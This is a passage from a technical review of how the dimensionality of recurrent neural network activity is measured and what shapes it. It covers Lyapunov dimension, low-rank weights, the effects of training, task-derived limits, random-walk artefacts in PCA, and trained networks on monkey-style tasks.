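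They followed a set of tiny perpendicular displacements along the network's path and measured the average rate at which each grows or shrinks. These rates are the Lyapunov exponents, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_N$. The first gives the growth rate of a short line of states, the sum of the first two gives the growth rate of a small area, and so on. The attractor dimension is the dimension at which a small volume neither grows nor shrinks:

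$$D = k + \frac{\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_k}{|\lambda_{k+1}|}$$

where $k$ is the largest number of leading exponents whose sum is at least zero. Suppose the first four exponents are 0.2, 0, −0.1 and −0.4. Lines, areas and three-dimensional volumes grow, at rates of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, but four-dimensional volumes shrink at a rate of 0.3. The dimension is 3 + 0.1/0.4 = 3.25.

For tanh networks of 1,000 units, the attractor dimension rose with $g$, peaked at less than 10 percent of $N$, and declined slightly at large $g$, where the linear measures levelled off. It also grew in proportion to $N$. The intrinsic dimension of a large chaotic network is therefore far below the number of units, but still large enough that the chaos involves many variables.

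The time step also affects dimension. Neuroscience models often use a small $\alpha$ in the update equation, such as 0.2, while many machine learning networks use $\alpha = 1$, which replaces their activity completely at each step. Engelken and colleagues found that the attractor dimension rises strongly as $\alpha$ approaches 1, so an untrained baseline should have the same $\alpha$ as the trained network.

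Training can greatly reduce the attractor dimension. Engelken and colleagues started from a chaotic network with $g$ = 1.5 and trained it to produce a sine wave using FORCE, a method that adds a rank-one term to the random weights. Afterwards the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero, the others were negative, and the attractor dimension was 1. Every stable cycle has dimension 1, whatever its shape or purpose, so the value shows that training replaced chaos with a cycle, but not that the cycle produces a sine wave.

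### Low-rank weights

Random weights with independent entries have full rank, so the recurrent input to the units can point in any direction. Low-rank weights make the activity low-dimensional by construction.

Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, analyse the simplest case, a linear network with rank-one weights and a single input:

$$\dot{\mathbf h} = -\mathbf h + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathbf u\,(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf h) + \mathbf m\,x(t)$$

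The recurrent term always points along $\mathbf u$ and the input term along $\mathbf m$, so activity that starts at zero stays in the plane spanned by $\mathbf u$ and $\mathbf m$. This holds for every input signal, both before and after training. With weights of rank $R$ and $M$ input channels, the same argument confines the activity to a linear subspace of at most $R+M$ dimensions. In nonlinear networks of the usual form, the limit applies only to the pre-activations, as in the ring network.

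Networks trained without any limit on rank are more informative than networks built to be low-rank, because researchers choose the rank of the latter. In the unconstrained networks, the weight changes made by training often have low rank. *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* describes the weight changes on several neuroscience tasks as low-rank matrices, and attributes their low rank to the low dimension of the tasks. The trained weight matrix is then a full-rank random matrix plus a low-rank change. This change can produce low-dimensional activity only if the random part is too weak to generate its own activity or if something suppresses that activity.

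*High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* tests how much of a trained network's behaviour comes from the low-rank part of its recurrent weights. The networks controlled an agent that earned a reward by stopping in a particular zone of a virtual track. On half the trials no cue marked the zone, so the network had to estimate the agent's position from its speed. The experimenters split the trained recurrent weights into rank-one pieces ordered by strength. The first two were on average about five times as strong as the mean of the others, and their output directions closely matched the first two principal components of the activity. Those two pieces seem to generate most of the activity's low-dimensional structure.

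A network rebuilt from the strongest five pieces earned over 75 percent of the rewards, but exceeding 99 percent required at least 224 pieces. A network with 128 pieces earned no rewards on uncued trials in a speed range not used in training. The many weak pieces corrected errors in the position estimate after changes in speed.

The principal components gave a similar result. Four were enough to track position, but full performance required 15, or more than 35 at new speeds. The sixth component carried only 4.1 percent of the variance, yet holding it fixed cut performance on uncued trials by 93 percent. So in this network, low-rank weights explain the low dimension, but a variance threshold would discard directions that the task requires.

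### Rich and lazy learning

The initial weight scale also affects how much training changes the activity. Suppose a model outputs the product of its two weights, $a$ and $b$, and the correct output is 2. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant. Starting from $a = b = 0.1$, the model reaches the correct output when both weights have grown to 1.41, about fourteen times their initial size. Starting from $a = 3$ and $b = 0$, it reaches the correct output at $a = 3.07$ and $b = 0.65$, so the large weight hardly changes.

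Researchers call learning rich when it reorganises the network's internal activity and lazy when it changes that activity little. Large initial weights tend to make learning lazier. The dimension of the activity after training mostly reflects the random initial weights in a lazy network, but depends more on the task and the training method in a rich one.

The rank of the initial weights matters as well as their scale. Liu, Baratin and colleagues (2024), in *How connectivity structure shapes rich and lazy learning in neural circuits*, found that high-rank initial weights usually lead to lazier learning and low-rank ones to richer learning, but that low-rank weights that already match the task can also produce lazy learning. This makes a low dimension harder to interpret, because a network can start with low-dimensional activity that suits its task and barely change during training.

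Ger and Barak show that the initial weights can leave a permanent trace that no measurement of activity would detect. In their rank-one linear network, with $\mathbf z$ as the readout weights, gradient descent in very small steps conserves the matrix

$$\mathbf z\mathbf z^\top+\mathbf v\mathbf v^\top-\mathbf m\mathbf m^\top-\mathbf u\mathbf u^\top$$

which is the counterpart of $a^2-b^2$. Four numbers, the overlaps of $\mathbf z$ and $\mathbf v$ with $\mathbf m$ and $\mathbf u$, determine the network's output. Six others, including the lengths of the four vectors, have no effect on the output but do affect later learning. Ger and Barak built two networks with the same four numbers and different values of some of the other six. The networks had indistinguishable activity and outputs, so every measure of dimension would have agreed. When both then trained on a new task, one got stuck on a long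 plateau and the other did not.

Training does not always lower the dimension. In *Gradient-based learning drives robust representations in recurrent neural networks by balancing compression and expansion*, Farrell, Recanatesi and colleagues (2022) found that networks learning to classify inputs could expand the dimension early in a trial and compress it later. Expansion helps distinguish classes that are not linearly separable, and compression removes differences that don't matter for the answer. Networks that were strongly chaotic before training learned this combination particularly well. A single dimension computed over whole trials would combine the two phases.

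### What one step of gradient descent can change

Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *KPFlow*, offer a more general account of why trained networks become low-dimensional. They ask how one step of gradient descent changes the hidden states, and split the answer into separate operations. Their standard example is the network

$$\dot{\mathbf z} = -\mathbf z + W\sigma(\mathbf z) + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf x$$

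where $\mathbf z$ is now the hidden state, in the form of pre-activations, $\sigma$ is the activation function and $\mathbf x$ is the input. One training step works as follows.

1. The difference between the output and its target gives an error signal for the hidden state at every moment of every trial.
2. Backpropagation carries these signals backwards through the trial. For each moment, this gives the effect that a small push to the state would have on the total error.
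3. Each recurrent weight changes according to the result for the receiving unit multiplied by the activity of the sending unit, averaged over all moments and trials. Input weights change in the same way.
4. The new weights alter the drive to every unit at every moment of every trial.
5. The altered drive moves the state off its old path, and the network's dynamics carry the deviation forward in time.

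In symbols, the change in the hidden states is

$$\delta\mathbf z = -\,\mathcal P\,\mathcal K\,\mathcal P^{*}(\mathrm{Err})$$

The propagator $\mathcal P$ is step 5, and its mirror image $\mathcal P^{*}$ is step 2. The parameter operator $\mathcal K$ combines steps 3 and 4. It converts the pushes that would reduce the error into the pushes that a change of weights can actually deliver. These differ because the same weights act at all moments and in all trials, so a correction at one moment also changes what happens at others. The strength of this side effect is

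$$k = \mathbf x\cdot\mathbf x' + \sigma(\mathbf z)\cdot\sigma(\mathbf z')$$

where the primes mark the second moment, which may belong to another trial. Moments with similar inputs and similar activity receive similar corrections.

This leads to a limit on rank. The change in drive at any moment is

$$\delta\mathbf f = \delta W\,\sigma(\mathbf z) + \delta W_{\text{in}}\,\mathbf x$$

so for each unit it is a weighted sum of the activity and input signals that are already there. If the post-activations span five directions and the input has two channels, the change in every unit's drive is a mixture of at most seven time courses. In a network of 256 units, a training step adjusts 66,048 recurrent and input weights and still can't get past those seven. Hazelden and colleagues prove a general version, in which the effective rank of $\mathcal K$ can't exceed the summed dimensions of the signals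 that the weights multiply. For the plain network above, the rank of the part of $\mathcal K$ due to each set of weights equals the dimension of the signal those weights multiply.

They compare this with a hypothetical form of learning that could push the state directly at every moment, rather than through the weights. Only the propagator would then shape the changes. The propagator had high rank in every network they examined, before and after training, so they identify $\mathcal K$ as the bottleneck. They have no proof that the propagator must have high rank.

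### Five hundred networks on one memory task

Hazelden and colleagues trained 500 tanh networks of 256 units with $g$ between 0 and 3. Each network received the coordinates of a point on a circle, then had to output them after a delay without the input. They trained the networks with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and counted a network as successful when its error fell to 5 percent of the final error of a network trained from $g$ = 0.

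Below about $g$ = 1.5, the untrained activity was already low-dimensional and settled at a single fixed point. The theoretical threshold for chaos is lower, at $g$ = 1, but the networks were small and received input, which can suppress chaos. At larger $g$, the untrained activity was chaotic. In one network with $g$ = 2.33, about 40 principal components accounted for 95 percent of the variance. This number can exceed the participation-ratio ceiling of 15 because a 95 percent threshold also counts many weak directions.

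After training, networks across the range of initial weight scales looked similar in plots of their first principal components, typically showing a ring of fixed points, one for each remembered location. Networks that started out chaotic quickly became stable and learned faster than the others. However, networks with larger initial weights still had higher-dimensional activity after training.

Hazelden and colleagues call the outcome a "collapse", which fits the chaotic networks better than the others. When $g$ was small, the untrained activity converged to a single point during the delay, and a single point can't store a location. Training had to turn that point into a ring, which raises the intrinsic dimension from 0 to 1 and the embedding dimension from 0 to at least 2. Training therefore can't have reduced the dimension in those networks, even though the final value is low.

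The effective rank of $\mathcal K$ rose with $g$ before training but reached only about 7 at $g$ = 3. After training, it was in a similar range for all $g$. Hazelden and colleagues suggest that chaotic networks learn faster because a higher-rank operator transmits more of the error correction.

The rank of 7 is hard to reconcile with the dimension of the activity. By their theorem, the dimension of the post-activations should contribute directly to the rank of $\mathcal K$ in this network, but the hidden states at $g$ = 2.33 needed about 40 components to reach the same 95 percent threshold. Averaging may be one reason for the mismatch. They computed a reduced version of the operator, and in one description they average over trials as well as times. Averaging over trials removes the differences between remembered locations and much of the chaotic variation, so the reduced operator could have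 a much lower rank than the full one.

Their Lyapunov dimension raises a similar problem. It reached 256 at $g$ = 3, equal to the number of units, whereas Engelken and colleagues found less than 10 percent of $N$. The dimension can equal $N$ only if the exponents sum to at least zero, but in the continuous-time network they average $-1/\tau$ at every $g$. Hazelden and colleagues describe combining trials before extracting the exponents, which may yield a different quantity from the dimension of a single attractor.

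They repeated the experiment with two changes to the network.

| Network | Range of $g$ | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0 to 3 | Chaotic at large $g$; rank of $\mathcal K$ about 7 at $g$ = 3 | Usually a ring of fixed points; higher dimension for larger $g$ |
| ReLU | Examples at 1.5 and 3 | Rank of $\mathcal K$ higher than for tanh | Often chaotic and high-dimensional at large $g$ |
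| GRU | 0 to 10 | Chaotic from about $g$ = 6; rank of $\mathcal K$ much higher at large $g$ | Fastest learning near $g$ = 6, slower above it |

A gated recurrent unit (GRU) has learned gates that control how much of its old state it keeps. In all three cases, the rank of $\mathcal K$ stayed below that of the propagator.

Another 500 GRU networks learned four related tasks at once. Two tasks required a response towards the stimulus and two required a response in the opposite direction, with or without a memory delay. When $g$ was below about 6, the activity consistently became most similar between tasks with the same response rule. Above that, the grouping became unpredictable, although the networks still learned the tasks. The initial weight scale can therefore change which tasks share directions in the state space, and the number of directions alone doesn't show this.

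### Is the network or the task responsible?

Hazelden and colleagues conclude that the collapse results from the structure of the network "over and above the nature of the underlying task". Part of this is well supported, because networks that solved the same task ended with different dimensions depending on their initial weights and activation function. The clearest example is the ReLU networks, some of which solved the memory task with chaotic, high-dimensional activity. The task therefore doesn't determine the dimension, and a low value in a tanh network partly reflects the choice of tanh and $g$.

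The rank limit supports the stronger claim less well. It holds because weights multiply existing signals, so it applies to any small weight change, including a random one. By itself, it can't explain why gradient descent would favour low-dimensional solutions over others the same weights could produce.

The limit also depends on the network's current activity. If the activity spans two directions, one training step can add only a few new time courses to the drive, which helps to explain why low-dimensional networks stay low-dimensional. But if the activity spans 40 directions and the input has two channels, the limit is 42, which does not force the dimension down. The limit is loosest for the chaotic networks, where the dimension really does collapse.

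A tight limit on one step doesn't bound the final result, because the limit applies to the change in drive, and the propagator can turn that change into a deviation along further directions. Training repeats this process thousands of times, and the available signals change as the activity changes. Hazelden and colleagues measured a low effective rank for the whole product $\mathcal P\mathcal K\mathcal P^{*}$, but their example is an untrained network at $g$ = 1.

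$\mathcal K$ also depends on the task. It includes the inputs directly, and the rest of it consists of activity that the inputs help drive. For a network with $g$ = 1.33, Hazelden and colleagues found only four sizeable modes in $\mathcal K$ before training, and these directly reflected the task's inputs. The task also constrains the error signal, which, with two outputs, points in at most two directions at any moment. So the bottleneck in this network may largely reflect the task's low dimensionality, transmitted through the weights. This is close to the explanation that *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* gives for low-rank weight changes.

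One task can't separate these explanations. The memory task has few inputs, two outputs and a single angle to remember, so a ring could form because the network learned exactly this structure or because its architecture forced it into a few dimensions. The four-task experiment doesn't help much, since all four tasks use locations on the same circle. A better test would keep the architecture, $g$ and training method the same and increase the number of independent angles to remember. If the dimension rose with the number of angles, the task would be setting it. If the dimension stayed low while the networks still succeeded, that would favour Hazelden and colleagues' account, although the intrinsic dimension can't be lower than the number of independent angles a network stores.

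## Inputs, trial design and smoothness in time

The inputs of an experiment can limit the intrinsic dimension of the activity, whatever the weights are. In the memory task above, trials differ only in one angle. If a network has no noise and always starts from the same state, its activity on that task can form at most a surface, whether or not it has learned anything.

### The k+1 limit

Suppose that $k$ continuous variables, such as the direction and strength of a stimulus, fix everything about a trial's input. Running the noiseless network turns these $k$ numbers and the time $t$ into a hidden state:

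$$\mathbf r = F(t, v_1, \dots, v_k)$$

If the network's dynamics are smooth, so is $F$. A smooth function can bend, stretch or flatten a set, but it can't increase its dimension. The states therefore have an intrinsic dimension of at most $k+1$. This limit doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it is the same for random and trained networks.

The kink in a ReLU is not a problem, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two values. But a step function can separate values that are arbitrarily close, as it does in the ring network.

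*A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann and colleagues, 2017) describes reaching movements in the same way. Time and reach angle form a cylinder, and the activity of a monkey's motor cortex is a curved image of that cylinder, with an intrinsic dimension of 2. The direction-response task that Fadanni and colleagues gave their networks also has one angle per trial, and lFCI estimated the dimension of the networks' activity at 2.35. A value near 2 is about as high as those trials allow, and an untrained network can reach it too, so it can't show that the network learned the task.

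If the experimenter uses only eight fixed directions, no variable is continuous, so $k = 0$ and the states lie on eight separate curves with an intrinsic dimension of 1. A random stimulus onset counts as a variable, but it doesn't raise the dimension if the network was at rest, because the state then depends only on the time since onset. For an input that keeps changing unpredictably, such as speech, $k$ is so large that the limit is useless.

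An estimate well below $k+1$ is more informative. If the trials vary five things independently and the states form a two-dimensional surface, the activity has lost or merged some of them. This can happen without learning, for example in a network with low gain that returns to rest soon after each stimulus. The limit does not constrain the embedding dimension, since a surface can curve through every dimension of the network's state space.

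### When the limit fails

The limit does not hold when there is noise, because every random number drawn during a trial is another variable. Independent noise in 256 units over 150 steps adds 38,400 variables to a trial, and the states can spread in all 256 directions. Fadanni and colleagues added noise to both the units and the inputs, so for their networks the limit applies only to structure larger than the noise.

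Starting states that vary between trials also add variables. They vary when trials run one after another without a reset, because each trial starts from the state the previous one left. The size of the effect depends on the network's memory. A unit that keeps 80 percent of its activity at each step and receives no input from other units retains about 3 parts in $10^{15}$ after 150 steps. A network that has learned to hold a value through a delay may carry it into the next trial, and each earlier trial that leaves a trace can add up to $k$ variables.

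Chaos doesn't break the limit, but it can make the limit impossible to detect with too few trials. In a network where the distance between similar states doubles every 15 steps, a small difference would grow about a thousandfold over 150 steps. With 200 trials whose directions are 1.8 degrees apart, even trials with adjacent directions would end in unrelated states, so a state's nearest neighbours would no longer come from trials with similar directions. The states would still lie on a surface, but one so stretched and folded that detecting it at the end of a trial would take roughly 200,000 trials. With fewer, the estimated dimension can be far above 2.

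The extreme case is one long run with constant input, where $k$ is 0 and the states form a single curve. But in a chaotic network, that curve winds through an attractor that may have dozens of dimensions. *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) uses the Lyapunov dimension because it describes the attractor, and notes that it gives the fractal dimension in typical systems. Neighbour-based estimates from a long run also approach the attractor's dimension if there are enough points.

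### Neural task complexity

Gao and colleagues derived a different limit, which applies to the participation ratio. It depends on how quickly the activity changes as well as on the trials.

The reasoning is easiest for a single trial whose centred states all have the same length, so that the participation ratio is 1 divided by the average squared cosine of the angle between two states. States close together in time point in nearly the same direction, so their squared cosine is near 1. The slower the activity and the shorter the trial, the larger the share of such pairs. If the cosine between states a time $s$ apart falls as $\exp(-s^2/\tau^2)$, the average over a long trial of duration $T$ is about $\sqrt{\pi/2}\;\tau/T$, and the participation ratio is

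$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau}$$

For one kind of trial, Gao and colleagues' limit on dimension is about $T/\tau$, where $T$ is the trial's length. The activity needs roughly a time $\tau$ to turn in a new direction, so it can explore only about that many directions.

The same argument works for any other variable. Neighbouring reach angles produce similar activity, so a full circle of angles allows only a limited number of directions. Gao and colleagues combine these limits into what they call the neural task complexity:

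$$\mathrm{NTC} = C\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{L_i}{\lambda_i}$$

The product runs over all $K$ task parameters, including time. Parameter $i$ has range $L_i$ and correlation length $\lambda_i$, which is how far the parameter has to change before the activity looks appreciably different. The constant $C$ is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ for one parameter and $2/\pi$ for two. Gao and colleagues prove that the participation ratio cannot exceed the value of the full expression or the number of recorded neurons.

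They tested the limit on two monkeys that reached from a central point in eight directions, taking 600 milliseconds per reach on average. In monkey H, activity had a correlation length of 126 milliseconds in time and 1.82 radians in angle. Time therefore allows $0.80\times600/126$, or about 3.8 dimensions, and angle allows $0.80\times6.28/1.82$, or about 2.8. The limit is their product, 10.5.

| | Recorded neurons | Neural task complexity | Participation ratio |
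|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey H | 109 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Monkey G | 42 | 8.6 | 4.6 |

If the reaches had taken half as long with the same correlation lengths, the limit for monkey H would have been about 5. Recording more neurons wouldn't raise this limit. Gao and colleagues predict that even if all of the roughly 500 million neurons in motor cortex were recorded, the ratio would stay below 10.5, provided the other neurons resemble the recorded ones. In support of this, discarding up to two thirds of monkey H's neurons left the dimension almost unchanged, and analyzing longer segments of activity raised it.

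Gao and colleagues conclude that motor cortex activity is as high-dimensional as the task and its own smoothness allow. This slightly overstates the result, since the measured ratios are 68 and 53 percent of the limit. But the comparison does undermine the usual reading of a low value as evidence of a special circuit, because the ratio of 7 from 109 neurons could not have been much above 10. They also show that a random smooth manifold, with no structure other than its smoothness, reaches the limit. A ratio far below the limit would be more interesting, as in their example of a fast network, recorded for a long time, whose connections amplify only a few directions.

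The limit depends on the network as well as the task, because the correlation lengths are computed from the network's activity. If training makes the activity nearly insensitive to a variable, the correlation length for that variable grows and the neural task complexity falls. The activity's dimension could then be close to the limit because of what the network learned.

Fadanni and colleagues computed the neural task complexity for their trained networks and found the bound generally loose and much larger than the intrinsic dimension, though one of their supplementary figures shows that it can also be lower. Both are possible because the bound applies to the participation ratio, which can itself fall below the intrinsic dimension. In the direction-response task, for example, one dominant component brings the ratio close to 1 in some networks, even though specifying time and angle still takes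 two numbers. Across the decision-making tasks, the participation ratio showed no correlation with the lFCI estimate. Neural task complexity is therefore useful for judging a participation ratio but a poor substitute for $k+1$.

### Short recordings of random networks

For chaotic activity under a constant input, Zhao and colleagues worked out how the participation ratio grows with the length of the recording. Once the recording is much longer than the correlation time, their result amounts to

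$$\frac{1}{D_T} \approx \frac{1}{D_\infty} + \frac{\tau}{T}$$

where $D_T$ is the ratio measured over a time $T$, $D_\infty$ is its value for an endless recording, and $\tau$ is now the integral of the squared autocorrelation. This is the earlier rule for small samples, with $T/\tau$ as the effective number of independent samples. It also agrees with Gao and colleagues' limit when $D_\infty$ is very large.

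In the cortex, correlation times are often about 100 milliseconds and a reach lasts about a second, so $T/\tau$ is about 10. If a random network has a long-run dimension of 80, the measured dimension is about 9, while independent neurons would give about 10. To approach the long-run dimension, $T/\tau$ must be much larger than the number of neurons. For 800 neurons, this means holding the conditions constant for much longer than 80 seconds.

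Zhao and colleagues compared random networks of 800 units with Gao and colleagues' monkey data. For recordings longer than the correlation time, the networks produced dimensions as low as those measured, though some of the matching networks received inputs strong enough to make the theory less reliable. For shorter recordings, the model didn't fit the data. The agreement for longer recordings is weak evidence that motor cortex is wired at random, because the theory allowed only values within a range of about 3 for them. The agreement is better evidence that such recordings can't distinguish random from organised wiring. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting the dimension for several window lengths, together with the correlation time.

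### Why slow random motion looks low-dimensional

Activity can drift at random in hundreds of dimensions and still appear to vary in only two or three. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the principal components of a random walk, in which every step adds an independent random displacement with mean zero.

1. In a space with many dimensions, independent displacements are nearly perpendicular. With steps of average squared length 1, the dot product of the states after $s$ and $t$ steps is therefore the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$.
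2. These dot products form an $n \times n$ matrix for a walk of $n$ steps. After centring, it has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the covariance matrix, apart from a constant factor.
3. For long walks, the eigenvectors of this matrix are cosine waves. The $j$-th one completes $j$ half-cycles over the walk, and its eigenvalue is close to $n^2/(\pi^2 j^2)$.
4. Since $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac19 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, the $j$-th component's share of the variance is

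$$p_j = \frac{6}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

The first component holds 61 percent of the variance, the second 15 percent and the third 7 percent. Three components are enough for 80 percent, six for 90 percent and twelve for 95 percent. The squared shares sum to 0.4, so the participation ratio is 2.5, however many dimensions the walk has. A neighbour-based estimate from a walk is about 2, as described earlier, so both kinds of measure can give similar low values that are misleading.

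Plots of the components look just as orderly. The first moves steadily from one end of its range to the other, and plotting the second against it gives a parabola. A first component that tracks time doesn't show that the network has an internal clock, since a random walk would also produce such a component. In one of Fadanni and colleagues' networks, the first component ran nearly parallel to time within the trial, most likely because activity started at zero and moved towards its response. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss Shinn's work on how principal components mislead, and warn that a result that feels simple may not be the right explanation.

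Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein confirmed the formula with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. It also held for the leading components in only 1,000 dimensions, with noise that was stronger in some directions than in others.

 

The effect depends on how slowly the activity forgets. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed walks with a pull towards the origin,

$$\mathbf x_t = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf x_{t-1} + \boldsymbol\xi_t$$

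where $\boldsymbol\xi_t$ is the random displacement. Such a walk behaves like a free one for only about $1/(\alpha(2-\alpha))$ steps, which is 3 steps for $\alpha$ = 0.2. Noise in unconnected units with that $\alpha$ therefore doesn't look low-dimensional over a 150-step trial. Recurrent connections can weaken the pull, however, and at an effective $\alpha$ of 0.002 the free walk lasts about 250 steps. If the pull is weaker in some directions than in others, the weakly pulled directions come to dominate the principal components.

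Pooling many trials largely removes the problem when the drift is independent from trial to trial. For 200 independent walks from the same starting point, the pooled ratio would be about 300 with unlimited units and about 140 with 256 units. The problem is greatest for a single long run, or for a few conditions averaged over many trials.

### Inputs that suppress chaos

Inputs can also lower the dimension by changing the dynamics. Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, drove random networks of 1,000 units with a sine wave that reached each unit at a random phase. The gain was 1.5, so the networks were chaotic without input. A weak 4 Hz input added an oscillation to the chaos. An input five times as strong removed the chaos, and each unit's activity then repeated every cycle. The weakest inputs that could remove the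 chaos had frequencies of a few hertz.

In *Interactions between Intrinsic and Stimulus-Evoked Activity in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Abbott, Rajan and Sompolinsky, 2009), about 100 principal components accounted for 90 percent of the variance in network activity without input. With a strong 5 Hz input, the activity followed a nearly circular orbit in a plane, with a little variance in other directions from the units' nonlinearity. The input spans only two directions, because a sine wave with any phase is a mixture of one sine and one cosine. The orbit's intrinsic dimension is 1, the $k+1$ limit for a noiseless network that receives the same input every time. These networks were untrained, so a large fall in dimension when a task begins doesn't require learning.

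Input doesn't always suppress chaos. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that if too few units receive the input, it can't stop the chaos however strong it is. The critical fraction of units depends only on how strong the chaos was without input. *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks* (2022) studies networks in which strong inhibition cancels excitation. An input common to all units has to be much stronger to suppress chaos in these networks, because the inhibition cancels most of it.

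Strengthening a constant input can raise the dimension at first. In Zhao and colleagues' calculation for random networks with $g$ = 3, the long-run participation ratio of the fluctuations rose by about 50 percent as the input grew stronger, then fell until the chaos disappeared. They attribute the rise to a weak input shifting the activity along the directions that already vary most. Units saturate there first, which evens out the variance across directions. They attribute the fall to a stronger input pushing some units permanently onto the flat parts of their activation function, which weakens the feedback that sustains the chaos.

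Activity can also have the same participation ratio under two inputs but fluctuate in different directions, so pooling trials with different inputs can give a higher dimension than any one input does. The average activity patterns raise the dimension further, since in a random network their own dimension grows with the number of inputs sampled. An experimenter can therefore raise the measured dimension of an untrained network just by using more inputs.

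### Stimuli and dimension in the cortex

Mazzucato and colleagues found that taste stimuli reduced the dimension of neural activity in the taste cortex of rats. They recorded 27 groups of three to nine neurons for five seconds before and after a taste reached the tongue. The participation ratio averaged 2.6 before the taste and 2.0 after it. These averages aren't directly comparable, because the first came from 73 to 129 trials per session and the second from only 7 to 11 per taste, but the fall remained significant after the researchers matched the number and length of the trials.

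The fall was sharpest in the first second after the taste, when adding a neuron to the group raised the dimension by only 0.07 on average, compared with 0.57 before the taste. The figure then recovered to 0.38. A simulated network of spiking neurons reproduced the difference between the periods before and after the taste. Mazzucato and colleagues built clusters of strongly interconnected neurons into the network by hand, so this too is an effect of inputs on an untrained network.

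Trial design has a larger effect in the mouse visual cortex recordings that Fadanni and colleagues reanalysed. They analysed the same mouse's responses to the 2,800 natural images, to 32 images from that collection and to stripes moving in 32 directions. Before estimating the dimension, they kept only the directions in neural activity space that held 99 percent of the stimulus-related variance.

| Stimuli | Components for 95% | Participation ratio | Two-NN | lFCI |
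|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,800 images (two recordings) | about 1,200 | about 140 | 55 and 30 | 215 and 189 |
| 32 images | 28 | probably 17 | 13 | 20 |
| 32 directions of stripes | 27 | 5 | 17 | 12 |

The published text gives the participation ratio for 32 images as about 171. That can't be right, because the stimulus-related responses to 32 images span at most 32 directions. The most likely intended value seems to be 17.

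Fadanni and colleagues take these results, together with those from their trained networks, as support for the view that stimulus complexity is a primary determinant of intrinsic dimension. The choice of trials does strongly affect the estimate. The same mouse could appear to have a visual code of about 200 dimensions when shown 2,800 images, or about 20 when shown 32. But much of this drop was unavoidable, because 32 average responses can't spread over more than 31 directions around their mean, whatever the images show.

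Comparing 32 images with 32 directions of stripes is a better test of complexity because both sets have the same number of stimuli. The participation ratio and lFCI are lower for the stripes, as expected, but Two-NN is higher. All the estimates for the stripes are well above 1, the intrinsic dimension expected if the responses depended smoothly on a single angle. Each direction appeared 117 times, so many of a response's nearest neighbours may be responses to the same direction. In that case, the neighbour-based estimates partly measure variation between repeats.

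## What trained networks show on tasks with known variables

The designer of a simulated task knows which variables each trial contains and can therefore compare a measured dimension with an expected one. Fadanni and colleagues did this for 20 tasks that imitate standard experiments with monkeys. All the stimuli and responses are directions. Each network has 65 input units. One signals whether to wait or respond, and the others form two rings of 32 units, one ring for each of two senses. A direction appears on a ring as a Gaussian bump of activity with a width of 22.5 degrees, peaking at the unit tuned to that direction. The 256 recurrent units drive a ring of 32 output units for the response and one more output unit that signals waiting.

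The tasks fall into three families.

- **Go (six tasks).** The network responds towards a stimulus, or away from it in the "anti" versions. It does so immediately, on a cue, or after a delay without the stimulus.
- **Decision making (ten tasks).** The network sees two stimuli, together or one after the other, and responds towards the stronger one.
- **Matching (four tasks).** The network sees two stimuli with a delay between them, and whether it responds depends on whether they match. Two stimuli match if they have the same direction or, in the category versions, if they lie in the same half of the circle.

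### A cone in the React-Go task

Fadanni and colleagues' main example is React-Go, the direction-response task described in earlier sections. In one network trained on it, the first principal component explained 64 percent of the variance, and the next four explained 5 to 10 percent each.

In the first three components, the hidden states form a cone. Its tip is the state of zero activity before the stimulus. When the stimulus appears, activity moves outwards to a ring of steady states, one for each response direction. The time within the trial and the response angle together specify each point on the cone. Fadanni and colleagues confirmed this with locally linear embedding, a method that flattens a curved surface while preserving each point's relation to its neighbours. The method turned the cone into a disc, with time as the radius and the response direction as the angle. The expected intrinsic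 dimension is therefore 2.

Parallel analysis gave 7, because the cone bends into several directions beyond the first three. The nonlinear estimates were 3.34 from maximum likelihood, 7.03 from Two-NN (2.05 after decimation) and 2.35 from lFCI (range 2.09 to 3.89). The lFCI value comes from neighbourhoods of fewer than about 1,000 points. Larger neighbourhoods gave estimates as high as 10 to 20, but lFCI's checks for curvature and fit discarded those estimates.

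### Results across tasks and trainings

The table gives the averages for the three families, with ten networks per task, and the dimension that Fadanni and colleagues expected for each.

| Family | Expected | Parallel analysis | Maximum likelihood | Two-NN | lFCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | about 2 | 6.43 | 3.09 | 7.42 | 2.41 |
| Decision making | about 3 | 7.08 | 2.23 | 5.26 | 3.16 |
| Matching | about 3 | 3.40 | 4.14 | 6.63 | 2.45 |

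In the Go family, all the lFCI estimates were between 2.2 and 2.6. For decision making, most networks had values of 2 to 3 when the stimuli appeared together and 3.5 to 4 when a delay separated them, with a few outliers in both cases. For matching, most values were between 2 and 2.5. One figure caption gives 3 to 4 for the matching tasks, but the text and table both give about 2.5. The category tasks produced some outliers, perhaps because networks were hard to train on them. On one of these tasks, networks reached only about 90 percent accuracy.

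Linear counts varied much more between networks trained on the same task. Parallel analysis gave between 6 and 11 dimensions on the basic Go and Anti tasks, and between 4 and 15 across the decision tasks. The participation ratio ranged from 1 to 5 in the Go family. One would expect this spread if every network learns a surface with the same few coordinates but bends it differently. Fadanni and colleagues suggest that the intrinsic dimension may be a "universal" property that depends on the computation a task requires and not on the architecture or the training.

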